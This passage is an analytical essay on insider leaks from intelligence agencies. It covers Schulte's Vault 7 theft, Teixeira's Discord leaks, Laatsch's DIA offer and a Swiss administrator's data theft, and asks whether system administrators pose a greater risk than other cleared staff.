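The rewound machine mattered because it could open the backups of every Atlassian service. A script backed up Confluence in two parts, a database with the text of the pages and a compressed folder with the attachments. Similar backups of the other services, most of them daily, were stored with these in one folder on the file server. Ordinary users could not see that folder, but the machines running the services had to be able to write to it, and each could open everything in it. An administrator signed in to the Confluence machine could therefore also read the backups of Stash, which contained the source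 code.

The backup also included Confluence's restricted pages, without the permission checks that protected them on the live site. One of these pages listed server passwords and was open only to the Operations Support Branch, where Schulte and Weber had worked. WikiLeaks published that page with the rest (emptywheel, *What Is the Root User?*, 2020).

Leedom concluded that WikiLeaks' material came from the March 3 Confluence backup, which was almost seven weeks old when Schulte copied it. Weber said that the first release appeared to contain everything on Confluence up to a certain date, as a backup would.

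Snowden had mostly collected pages one after another, but Schulte could take the whole wiki in a couple of existing backup files. Software that detects bulk downloading, which the House Intelligence Committee recommended after studying Snowden, would probably have missed this. Backups needed a separate restriction that let a service add new copies to the backup folder but not read old ones. That would have made the reverted machine far less useful to Schulte.

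### The task force's findings

WikiLeaks released the material in 26 installments between March and November 2017 under the names Vault 7 and Vault 8. Weber called the effect on the CIA's work "crippling", and prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The CIA's redacted *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and describes day-to-day security at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the developers' parent unit, as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, the center had no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

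Putting the tools in compartments would have limited what an ordinary developer could take, but it would have done little to stop Schulte, because a common backup folder would have held all the compartments. The task force went further than access lists and recommended separating the tools and the people who worked on them, on physically and logically divided systems, with strict enforcement of need-to-know.

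DevLAN also had no user activity monitoring and no robust auditing of its servers, so the task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken. It estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. The uncertainty over Snowden's 1.5 million documents was much smaller, because the NSA could at least count what he had touched.

The CIA did not detect the copying in the almost 11 months before the first publication. The task force admitted that if a hostile state had received the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's other systems of this type.

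In *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems*, a Washington Post story reprinted by IOL, a former intelligence official accepted most of the findings but denied that the unit had been careless about its secrets. The official said that access to the network was highly restricted and that the developers had assumed its auditing was more detailed than it was. Contractors maintained the network, and there had been "a misunderstanding" between them and the people who ran the unit. This defense is believable, but it means that the unit's professional hackers never tested whether their own network would detect a theft.

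### Why the safeguards stopped at the office network

The CIA divided its computers between an enterprise system, which was the main network for office work, and mission systems such as DevLAN, which individual operational units managed for their own purposes. The enterprise system had activity monitoring, and the task force considered the CIA an early leader in securing it. But the system's privileged users still did not need a second proof of identity in 2016, so the former official was generous in saying that it followed the "gold standard" for detecting insider threats.

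Mission units had built their own systems for years because they wanted particular functions quickly. A team that tests malicious software needs machines it can wreck and rebuild, which a central IT department might be slow to allow. But this left each owner to decide how to police its own system, or whether to do so at all. No single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable when one was not. The task force blamed the slow spread of monitoring on "resource choices and cultural resistance".

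The agency's staff reviews had the same gap. Frequent security reviews and training concentrated on privileged users of the enterprise system and left out privileged users of mission systems and people with extraordinary access, such as the group's developers. Schulte fell into both omitted categories. The NSA struggled for three years after Snowden to count its privileged users, and a count by job title at the CIA would have missed Schulte because he was a developer.

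DevLAN had official accreditation and met all the agency's requirements at the time, so the center's managers could reasonably say they had broken no rule. The requirements seem to have been the problem. More than three years after the White House standards required monitoring on every classified network, the CIA's rules still did not require it on DevLAN.

In 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set minimum cybersecurity standards for federal agencies but exempted the intelligence agencies, expecting them to take extra care on their own. Senator Ron Wyden, who obtained the task force's report and gave it to the Post, called the exemption a mistake. Minimum standards might have eliminated the shared passwords, but they would not necessarily have brought monitoring to DevLAN, since the CIA already had a White House standard for that and had not applied it there.

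### The Gold folder

The Gold folder, a protected area of DevLAN's file server, held the finished versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, even though WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of its archive.

The task force gave three reasons. The folder was better protected than Confluence or Stash. WikiLeaks had published older code from Stash, although Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit. The folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to export. The third reason weakens the case for separation, because a thief with an hour to spare might have left that much data behind even if nothing had restricted access to it.

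The backup folder and the Gold folder were both on the file server and closed to ordinary users. The backup folder had to be open to machines that Schulte administered, but the Gold folder apparently did not, so his rights over the Atlassian servers were no help in reaching it. If that is what kept the Gold folder safe, the effective protection was one that also applied to an administrator.

### Shared passwords and the three trials

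Schulte denied being WikiLeaks' source, and the CIA's poor security gave him his best argument. Schneier on Security's *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired* (2020) reports that the password for the Confluence machine was "123ABCdef", and that the whole team shared it and the host's password on an internal page. In January 2015, one colleague wondered on that page whether security staff would have a heart attack if they saw it, and another pointed out that only the branch could open it.

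Schulte's lawyers argued at the first trial that any of hundreds of employees and contractors might have had the same access. Emptywheel's *The Discovery Refrigerator* reports that Schulte had already put the number at 200 in an account he sent to a reporter from jail. Both figures overstate how many people had the shared passwords, since all of DevLAN had fewer than 200 users and a branch usually had 10 to 20 developers. But even 10 or 20 is a lot of people to have the master password to a server. The March 3 backup was on the network for 44 days before anyone changed the passwords, and a colleague could in principle have copied it in that time.

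Prosecutors answered that Schulte had in March 2015 put the host's password on one of the shared pages. His email that day shows he was moving it from another page the branch already shared, so he did not start the practice. He also said he had repeatedly warned people about the risk. Weber denied this and said he would have told Schulte to fix it.

Leedom traced the April 20 session on the host to Schulte's workstation and the private key stored there. The shared passwords no longer worked, so this evidence did not depend on them. He said that investigators had examined every device on the network and repeatedly traced the suspicious activity to Schulte. Because the network lacked proper monitoring, finding nothing suspicious about other users does less to rule them out than it might seem. Reverting the Confluence machine to an earlier state is stronger evidence against Schulte, because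 he had no authorized reason to do it.

On March 9, 2020, the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the theft and leak charges. He represented himself at the 2022 retrial. The June 24 transcript in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022) shows him cross-examining Leedom and challenging the assumption that the backup folder could be reached only from the machines running the services. If others could have opened the folder directly, a thief would not have needed to restore anything to an earlier state. Leedom agreed that part of his theory depended on those access controls, but he stood by it.

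The jury deliberated for nearly three days, according to Shadowproof, and on July 13, 2022, convicted Schulte on nine counts of espionage, computer hacking and obstruction. Judge Jesse Furman later threw out one obstruction count and upheld the rest, Reuters reported in *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury convicted Schulte in September 2023 over images of child sexual abuse that the FBI had found on his home computer.

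Prosecutors described the leak as revenge for the CIA's response to Schulte's security breaches. They asked for a life sentence, according to MCAC's *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks sentenced to 40 years* (2024). On February 1, 2024, Furman sentenced him to 40 years. RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case* calls this the longest sentence so far for disclosing defense information, excluding cases of traditional spying for a foreign state. It is five years longer than Manning's, though Schulte's term also covers the abuse images.

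## IT support staff after the reforms: Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch

Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch both entered government service in 2019, six years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and both later carried classified information out of secure buildings on paper. Teixeira repaired computers for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts and posted secrets in an online chat group. Laatsch was an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in the division that monitors the agency's own staff for signs of disloyalty, and he offered secrets to a foreign government. Neither man seems to have needed administrative rights to read what he took, because their jobs gave them access to intelligence they didn't need for their work. The reforms after Manning and Snowden had focused on removable media, large downloads and privileged users.

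### A technician's access to JWICS

Teixeira's main job was to maintain and troubleshoot other people's classified workstations, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He received a clearance for compartmented intelligence in June 2021 and access to JWICS for maintenance. That access also let him read the intelligence on the network. He used a secure workstation to make hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties.

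Teixeira shared what he found on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Prosecutors date his first posts to about January 2022, while the FBI, cited in the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's report, puts them as early as February. At first he typed out paragraphs. Around January 2023 he switched to photographs of documents, which he reportedly took at home because he feared being caught copying text at work. The leaks covered troop movements in Ukraine, supplies for Ukrainian forces and internal arguments in countries such as Britain, Israel and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jack Teixeira, who leaked Pentagon documents, pleads guilty to obstructing justice*.

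Teixeira probably needed only an ordinary JWICS account and his clearance to get the documents he took, though he may well have had administrative rights over the workstations he repaired. Colleagues saw him reading intelligence websites, and prosecutors said he found the documents by searching, not by breaking into closed files. The NSA's main remedy after Snowden was to take privileged access away from people who did not need it, which would not have kept Teixeira off those websites.

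Alarms for bulk copying would not have caught Teixeira either. He was active for about 15 months, so even 900 searches would average only two a day, whereas an investigator had counted more than 149,000 connections by Manning in a single day. Teixeira's searches were suspicious because of his job. In 2011, Pentagon officials had admitted that checking a user's role would do little to restrict an intelligence analyst like Manning, who needed to read widely. Teixeira did not need to read any intelligence, so a role check on the websites would have been easy to justify and would have stopped most of what he did.

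### "Know your why"

Some people in the wing believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find on JWICS. The inspector general said they had conflated system access with need-to-know. The mistake was easy to make because a user who can open a website sees no sign that he or she should not be there.

The squadron encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission and why the classified networks had to keep running, an effort it called "know your why". The inspector general judged this improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the purpose required. The briefings also made it unclear when anyone could question a technician's need to know. An airman who had just sat through a briefing about a war could say that reading more about it helped him understand the mission,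 and a colleague who saw him reading would have no obvious reason to object.

The aim was reasonable, because technicians will probably repair a server more carefully if they know what depends on it. But a supervisor could have told them that analysts used a particular link to warn troops, without showing the technicians the warnings.

### The four incidents

Members of Teixeira's unit caught him seeking out intelligence four times in about six months. The table follows the inspector general's account.

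| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the squadron did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Informed his supervisor but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note but never checked what it said or whether he did; ordered him to stop taking notes and to stop research he had no need for; wrote a memorandum |
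| October 25, 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be classified information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a second memorandum |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memorandum; told senior members of the squadron about three of the incidents; gave security officials a much milder version |

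The security officials never received the memoranda, so they took no further action. The squadron had twice ordered Teixeira to stop, but he could still open the same websites in January.

The inspector general concluded that full reports would probably have led security officials to restrict Teixeira's access, shortening the leak by several months. The September incident came almost seven months before the FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023, and about four months before he began posting photographs. A prompt report could therefore have stopped him from posting any photographs, though not the text he had already posted since the start of 2022.

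Three people understood that they had to report what they knew but intentionally did not, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". Others were confused because some regulations allowed people to report certain incidents to a supervisor, while anything involving compartmented information had to go to the proper security official. The Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* adds that investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking, although they did know he kept reading things he should not.

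Formal discipline was also slow. Teixeira was on federal orders, so the wing had to coordinate any punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some supervisors avoided this by giving a verbal warning or writing a memorandum. As a result, an airman could collect several memoranda without anyone outside the squadron noticing.

A less drastic response might have made reporting easier. Supervisors who expected a report to end a young man's career had a reason to keep quiet, even if they were worried. They might have been more willing to block his access to intelligence websites for a month while he continued to repair computers.

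### Night shifts and printers

At night, when the wing had no intelligence missions, Teixeira's three-person crew had the Top Secret facility to themselves. Their main tasks were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. One of them sometimes spent hours alone in another part of the building doing maintenance.

The inspector general found that the facility had no controls for monitoring print jobs or rules about what people could print. Anyone on the night shift could have opened JWICS sites and printed many documents without supervision or detection. The Pentagon had been restricting discs and thumb drives on classified machines for more than a decade, but the wing had no comparable restriction on printing.

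Two-person control would have been awkward for a crew of three, because any job elsewhere in the building would leave one person alone. It would have been simpler to turn off the printers when no mission was under way, or to have someone on the day shift review a log of the night shift's printing.

### What was technical and what was supervisory

Two of the failures were technical. Technicians could open intelligence websites with their access, and nobody monitored the printers. Most of the others concerned supervision, including the unreported incidents, the briefings and the unsupervised nights. The wing's information security program had also done little of substance before 2023. Inspectors gathered the views of 199 people there, and 80% thought the security training was ineffective. Members described trusting coworkers without checking their need to know, leaving classified terminals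 unlocked and letting people follow one another through doors. Newsday reported that Teixeira's defense lawyers blamed a toxic culture, poor training and a lack of supervision. The inspectors' findings support at least the last two complaints.

Personnel security also failed. Investigators found negative information during Teixeira's background check, but officials granted his clearance anyway. As was normal practice, they did not pass the details to his unit. The inspector general thought that Teixeira might have qualified for closer monitoring, and that his unit might have acted sooner if it had known about the concerns.

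The technical failures were probably more important than the supervisory ones, although the supervisory failures are easier to condemn because people had the relevant facts and withheld them. Teixeira had been posting secrets for around six months before the first recorded incident, so even perfect reporting would not have prevented those leaks. All four warnings also depended on somebody noticing him by chance. The inspector general wrote that "the ability to proactively identify anomalous behavior" would have helped the Air Force's central insider threat office, which implies that the office's software had not flagged him. If his account had given him access only to the pages he needed for maintenance, his colleagues' silence would have mattered much less.

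### Punishments and reforms

From September 2023, Air National Guard leaders took action against 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing, and two already suspended commanders lost their posts permanently. The Air Force also reassigned the mission of the wing's intelligence group to other units. These penalties gave supervisors elsewhere a strong reason to report problems, though the loss of a whole group's mission may also have confirmed some people's fear of an overreaction.

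When the Air Force published the investigation in December 2023, it announced that it had improved enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and printed information. It had also clarified what individuals and commanders must report, issued more guidance on physical security and changed its training. Its personnel security systems would have to record a handover when someone changed assignments. These changes followed a 45-day Pentagon review that began in April, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*.

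The changes match the inspector general's findings fairly closely, but the Air Force described them only in general terms. It did not announce that technicians would lose access to intelligence websites, the change most likely to have stopped Teixeira. Clearer reporting rules should help people who did not know where to report, but they would help less in cases like that of the three people who knew and chose not to.

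In March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information. Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him that November to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. At a court-martial in March 2025 he also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and admitted smashing a phone, a hard drive and an iPad with a hammer and telling a friend to destroy messages. Under a plea deal, military prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders, and the military judge gave him a dishonorable discharge with no more time in custody, as West Hawaii Today's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to military obstruction charges* (2025) reports.

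Prosecutors said Teixeira leaked to impress online friends. He told the court-martial that he had been "exposing and correcting the lies" of President Biden about the war in Ukraine. The prosecutors' explanation fits his behavior better, since someone who wanted to correct the public record would have had little reason to confine himself to a chat group.

### Nathan Laatsch's offer

Laatsch had a degree in cyber security and joined the DIA in 2019. By 2025 he was a data scientist and IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division. His duties included "enabling user activity monitoring on individuals with access to DIA systems," among them people under investigation, according to the FBI affidavit quoted in Bastille's *DIA Insider Threat Analyst Arrested for Classified Information Leak Attempt* (2025). He also helped law enforcement agencies use insider threat tools. JNS's *Former US Defense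 Intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that he had a Top Secret clearance and access to special access programs.

In early 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government to offer finished intelligence reports, some unprocessed intelligence and other classified documents. He wrote that he disagreed with the Trump administration's values and wanted to support the values the United States had once stood for. He also advertised "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity," according to Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info*.

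The government Laatsch approached alerted the United States. American officials have not named that government, but ClearanceJobs reports that The Washington Post identified it as Germany. Laatsch had attached pictures of two government identification cards with his name and photograph blacked out, and the FBI identified him from other information on one of them. An undercover agent posing as a foreign official then began corresponding with him. Laatsch told the agent that his job gave him access to several repositories of classified information, as ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* recounts from court records.

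Over three days in late April, Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his clothing. On May 1 he left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia. It held typed versions of nine documents with markings up to Top Secret. He later asked for citizenship in exchange for more, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He copied further documents between May 15 and May 27, and FBI agents arrested him on May 29 as he delivered them.

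Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to transmitting national defense information. He faces up to life in prison at his sentencing, scheduled for January 27, 2027, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026). No foreign government received the documents, because the FBI controlled both deliveries. Ten weeks after his plea, another IT worker, Abraham Lemma, admitted conspiring to spy for Ethiopia. Lemma had been a contractor at three agencies, including the office that runs America's spy satellites, according to *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (Department of Justice, 2026).

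### Small amounts on paper

Laatsch complained to the agent that many documents each took him 40 to 60 minutes to copy by hand and filled two pages of notebook paper. At that rate, the nine documents on the thumb drive would have taken six to nine hours. One person copying Manning's 700,000 documents at 50 minutes each would need about 290 years of full-time work.

Copying by hand therefore limits how many documents a thief can take, but not how much harm each one does. A two-page report can identify an informant. Snowden collected pages in bulk. Laatsch chose his documents partly by what he assumed the foreign government would want, and nine documents chosen that way might be more useful to a spy service than thousands taken at random.

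The following table compares what the main controls would probably have done against each man.

| Control | Teixeira | Laatsch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking removable media | No effect; he took text and paper documents | No effect; he carried out handwritten notes |
| Detecting bulk downloads | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person control for copying to removable media | No effect | No effect |
| Limiting each account to what the job requires | Would have stopped most of it | Depends on how much intelligence his monitoring work required him to read |
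| Reviewing what people print | Would probably have exposed the documents he took home | No effect |

According to Bastille, a company that sells wireless monitoring equipment, the Pentagon required continuous monitoring for wireless devices in secure rooms after the Discord leaks. This may catch other people, but it would not have caught Teixeira, who photographed his documents at home, or Laatsch, who wrote his material out by hand.

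Limiting what an account can open is the only control in the table that works regardless of how the information leaves the building. It is also the hardest to maintain, because someone has to decide what each job requires and revise that when the job changes. The decision is easy for a repair technician but much harder for someone who investigates colleagues, since judging whether a colleague had a reason to open a document may require opening it too.

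### Who watches the monitoring staff

An agency that monitors its administrators needs people to run the monitoring software, and those people also gain privileged access. Some of this software records keystrokes and takes screenshots, so its operators may see compartmented documents that other people open. They also learn what triggers an alarm. The White House standards restrict that knowledge to a limited group, which included Laatsch.

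According to the affidavit, Laatsch gave the undercover agent a significant amount of detail about how the DIA and other agencies monitored and audited their staff. A foreign intelligence service could have used that information to help any spies it had in those agencies avoid detection, so it may have been more valuable than the nine documents.

Laatsch, who could see the list of people under investigation, also thought that his position protected him. On May 10 he told the agent that it would not be easy for his colleagues "to open a case on me without my knowledge". He explained that they would first have to change his permissions to hide the case from him, and that he would notice the change.

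By then the FBI had been investigating him for weeks. It ran the operation from outside his division, using an undercover agent and watching the park. Cameras at the DIA recorded him writing notes and putting them in his socks. None of this seems to have depended on a permission he could check, so his confidence would have been better justified if only his own colleagues had been investigating him.

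Bastille calls Laatsch's belief that he could avoid detection accurate, pointing out that he copied documents for three days without setting off an alert. This is weak evidence, because the FBI had already identified him and had good reason to let him continue. The lack of an alert does not show whether the DIA's monitoring would have caught him without the tip.

ClearanceJobs compares the Laatsch case with that of Jonathan Toebbe, who offered American naval nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and came to the FBI's attention because Brazil reported him. The tip about Laatsch was lucky, since a hostile government would have had every reason to say nothing about an offer from either man.

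Nextgov's opinion article *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) argues that fixed rules struggle to detect unusual behavior in a privileged job like Laatsch's. It recommends software that learns each user's normal pattern and flags departures from it. Such software would suit a technician like Teixeira, whose normal work should involve almost no intelligence reports, unless he had been reading them from the start. Laatsch's normal pattern was probably more varied, so three extra documents a day might not have stood out. The article also recommends hiding users' names from the analysts who review alerts. This could stop analysts from excusing a friend, though in a small division they might guess who it was. Even with these measures, an alert about Laatsch would have been of little use if it had gone only to him or his coworkers.

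The loophole Laatsch described has a fairly simple remedy. If members of a monitoring team can see only the cases assigned to them, a member sees no change when a case is opened on them. But whoever administers the case system can still see everything in it, so the agency needs a second group, outside the division and with separate tools, to watch the first.

Two groups can watch each other, which avoids the need for an endless series of watchers. Suppose an agency has 40 monitoring staff and a separate group of four, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of turning disloyal in a given year. The chance of at least one disloyal member is about 3.9% in the large group and 0.4% in the small one. The chance that both groups have at least one in the same year is about 0.016%, or one in 6,400, and those people would still have to find each other and cooperate.

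The odds are worse if the same political events anger people in both groups, as the events of early 2025 angered Laatsch, or if the second group exists mainly on paper. Four people who watch 40 trusted colleagues may go years without finding anything, and a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that the agency does not need them.

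## Whether administrators leak more often than other insiders

No public count of spies or leakers shows that system administrators are more likely to turn than other cleared staff. There is much better evidence that an administrator who does turn can take more than most analysts could. People who call administrators an agency's weak point may mean either risk. Screening and supervision address how likely someone is to turn, while limits on access address how much they can take.

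### The occupations of American spies

The main public count comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research office founded after the arrest of the Navy communications specialist John Walker. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes 209 Americans whose espionage came to light in those years. Most were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. It counts leaks, undeclared work for a foreign government, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets as espionage. The table shows the fields people worked in when their espionage began.

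| Field | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and intelligence | 25 | 23 | 12 | 60 |
| Scientific and professional | 18 | 12 | 18 | 48 |
| General and technical | 10 | 22 | 11 | 43 |
| Functional support and administrative | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

System administrators have no category of their own and might fit into any of the first four. The largest field, communications and intelligence, combines the people who ran communications with the people who analyzed intelligence, which are roughly the two groups one would want to compare. Walker and Manning would probably both belong in it. Many spies, including 29 of the 67 who began after 1989, had no clearance and often relied on an accomplice who had one.

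The data is also mostly old, since 142 of the 209 people began spying before 1990, when there were far fewer computer networks to administer. Herbig found that only four of the 30 who began in the 1970s were known to have used information technology in their spying, compared with 21 of the 32 who began in the 2000s. Even an exact count of administrators over the whole period would therefore be a poor guide to the risk today.

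Herbig wrote that none of the 209 people in her study had the most sophisticated computer skills, and that the closest example was Snowden, whom she left out because he had not been tried. This is a little inconsistent, since she counted earlier defectors such as Edward Howard. Leaving Snowden out hardly affects the total, but it matters for leakers because the study has only seven. They were a Pentagon official, a Navy lawyer, an FBI linguist, a nuclear specialist at the State Department, a former CIA officer, an FBI bomb technician and Manning. None of them was a system administrator, so adding Snowden makes the share of administrators one in eight. Even if these eight were a random sample of leakers, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%.

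PERSEREC's earlier studies do not add independent evidence, because all of the studies draw on the same growing database. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people, and *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173.

### Administrators and sabotage

Administrators are much more prominent in research on sabotage. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, studied insiders who had deliberately damaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, the industries and services a country depends on. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005). Almost all the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access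 when they were hired, according to a passage quoted in FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005).

Most of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organization they attacked, and revenge was at least part of the motive, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage*. Dawn Cappelli of CERT told PropertyCasualty360 that some employers never disabled a departing administrator's access, while others tried but missed "one access control gap". Eleven years later, the CIA also tried to disable Schulte's access but missed a gap.

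This is good evidence about who commits sabotage, but weaker evidence about who steals information. Someone who wants to wipe a company's servers usually needs the right to change or delete what is on them, so few successful saboteurs lack it. A thief only needs to read and copy, which an analyst can do with an ordinary account. Herbig summarizes later guidance from CERT's parent institute that treats sabotage, fraud and the theft of intellectual property as separate threats.

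The study also started from incidents of sabotage, so it shows how many saboteurs had privileged access, not how many people with privileged access became saboteurs. Even if almost all saboteurs had such access, sabotage could still be rare among the people who have it.

### The number to divide by

To compare administrators with other insiders, a researcher would have to divide the number of leakers in each group by the number of people employed in it. Nobody publishes the number of administrators with access to classified systems, and the NSA could not reliably count its own privileged users before 2013.

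The answer depends heavily on the missing figure for administrators' share of cleared staff. Suppose one leaker in eight is an administrator. If administrators make up 2% of cleared staff, each is about seven times as likely to leak as a colleague in another job. If they make up 20%, each is only a little more than half as likely. The share could plausibly vary this much with the definition alone, because "administrator" might mean only people with full control of a server or everyone in computer support.

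Depending on the definition, a researcher could also count all, some or none of Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira as administrators. Schulte was officially a developer, Snowden had become an analyst by the time he left, and Teixeira probably needed only an ordinary account.

A raw count of cases can mislead because it does not account for the size of the group. Contractors' share of American spies rose from 11% or 12% in the earlier periods to 21% among those who began spying after 1989. Herbig thought this probably reflected the government's expanded hiring of contractors after September 2001. If so, the increase does not mean that contractors became less loyal. The number of administrators must also have grown as agencies moved their work onto networks, so cases among them would likely have increased even if administrators were as trustworthy as before.

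### The cases nobody hears about

Known cases are also a biased sample, because an agency learns about a public leak when it is published, but a foreign intelligence service that receives secrets has reason to keep quiet. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and American prosecutors unsealed her indictment only in 2013. Walter Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years before the FBI arrested them in 2009. An administrator who began spying in 2012 could likewise remain unknown to the public until the 2040s.

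The 2002 PERSEREC report, as quoted by History News Network, states that classified records contain espionage cases that have not been made public. Administrators could be more or less common among these unnamed spies than among the named ones. They may be better at avoiding notice because copying files is part of their job, but a spy who wants to stay in place for decades may prefer an analyst's post, where reading intelligence looks normal.

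Most leakers to the press are never identified either. According to Herbig, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but indicted nobody. Many leaks come from officials who want to test a policy or influence a story. Administrators are therefore probably responsible for only a small share of all leaks, though that share is not a measure of how likely any one administrator is to leak.

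The government's priorities also affect the number of known leakers. The Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen leakers, more than all its predecessors since 1945. According to an essay published by the CIA, a 2003 article on the psychology of spies did not discuss leaking because it was not then a leading threat. The prosecutions would have raised the number of known leakers even if staff had leaked no more than before.

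Administrators sometimes leak, as do analysts, lawyers and linguists. No good statistics show that administrators are especially disloyal or especially loyal.

### An analyst and an administrator

Asif Rahman was an analyst who had worked for the CIA since 2016 and had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. He pleaded guilty to retaining and transmitting Top Secret national defense information, which appeared on a social media platform in October 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. He probably needed only an analyst's ordinary access. Because the material was posted publicly, the agency would have learned of the leak even without monitoring its staff.

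The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service came much closer to missing a theft by one of its administrators. In the spring of 2012, an IT specialist copied data from its protected internal network and took it home on external hard drives. Reports that December, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Swiss spy warning sent to CIA, MI6 after secret data theft*, put the amount at "terabytes". The figure in the indictment was 507.1 gigabytes, about half a terabyte, according to the Federal Criminal Court's judgment, *Urteil vom 23. November 2016 und Entscheid vom 5. Juli 2017* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2016).

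The 507.1 gigabytes would still come to about 33 million pages at the rate the CIA used for Schulte's theft. But that figure overstates the number of documents, because the man who took the data had copied whole virtual machines, including their operating systems. The data consisted of only 159 files.

These machines included the mail server, which held the messages of all the service's staff, and the domain controller, which checks users' identities and passwords. Prosecutors said he had exported both with his root administrator credentials. A police specialist who sampled the data for the court found the real names of agents, warnings from foreign intelligence services, messages about ransom demands and more than 5,000 documents on the Iranian nuclear negotiations. Some of the material was harmless, such as reports compiled from public sources.

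An analyst at the same service could presumably have copied their own mail and any reports the job gave them access to. The administrator could copy everyone's mail at once, without reading it or knowing whose messages were valuable. The Atlantic Council quotes a source who said his rights gave him access to most or all of the service's networks.

The service's software had logged 23,419 files that he copied to various drives in 2012, of which investigators later found 22,877. This was a far better record than the NSA had of Snowden's copying or the CIA had of Schulte's, but a UBS banker in Bern exposed him. He had asked the banker about opening a numbered account, explained that he worked in IT for the defense ministry, and said he expected between 100,000 and a million francs for supplying data. The banker thought the conversation might be a test and notified the authorities, Swissinfo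 reported.

Police arrested the man on May 25, 2012, and found at his home an unaddressed letter offering the data for sale. He said he had only wanted to read what his bosses wrote about him, because he felt bullied. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court did not believe him and convicted him of a serious case of political espionage, though it found no proof that anyone else had received the data. The court considered five years in prison appropriate for a healthy offender, but gave him a suspended sentence of 20 months because a severe delusional disorder had greatly impaired his responsibility.

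A parliamentary inspection also blamed the service. The service's chief, Markus Seiler, had played down its part in the breach and signed off on security measures that nobody had carried out, according to Swissinfo.

The Swiss case is strong evidence of how much one administrator could copy in a few weeks at a small service, but almost no evidence of how often administrators leak. Such a theft could easily have stayed out of the statistics, since a less talkative thief might have found a buyer without anyone noticing.

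### Likelihood and scale together

The average loss from a group of staff is the number of people in it, multiplied by the chance that each is disloyal and by the share of the secrets each can expose. In the hypothetical agency with 40 compartments, 200 analysts can each read 5% of the secrets and five administrators can read all of them. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal, the average loss is 1% of the secrets from the analysts (200 × 0.001 × 5%) and 0.5% from the administrators (5 × 0.001 × 100%).

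The analysts are thus the larger risk as a group, because there are 40 times as many of them, but each administrator poses 20 times the risk of one analyst. Even if administrators were ten times less likely to turn, each would still cause, on average, twice the loss that an analyst does. An agency can therefore justify restricting administrators' access first without knowing which group is more loyal, unless it believes that administrators are at least 20 times less likely to turn.

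Averages also understate the danger from administrators, because an agency that loses every compartment at once has nothing to fall back on.

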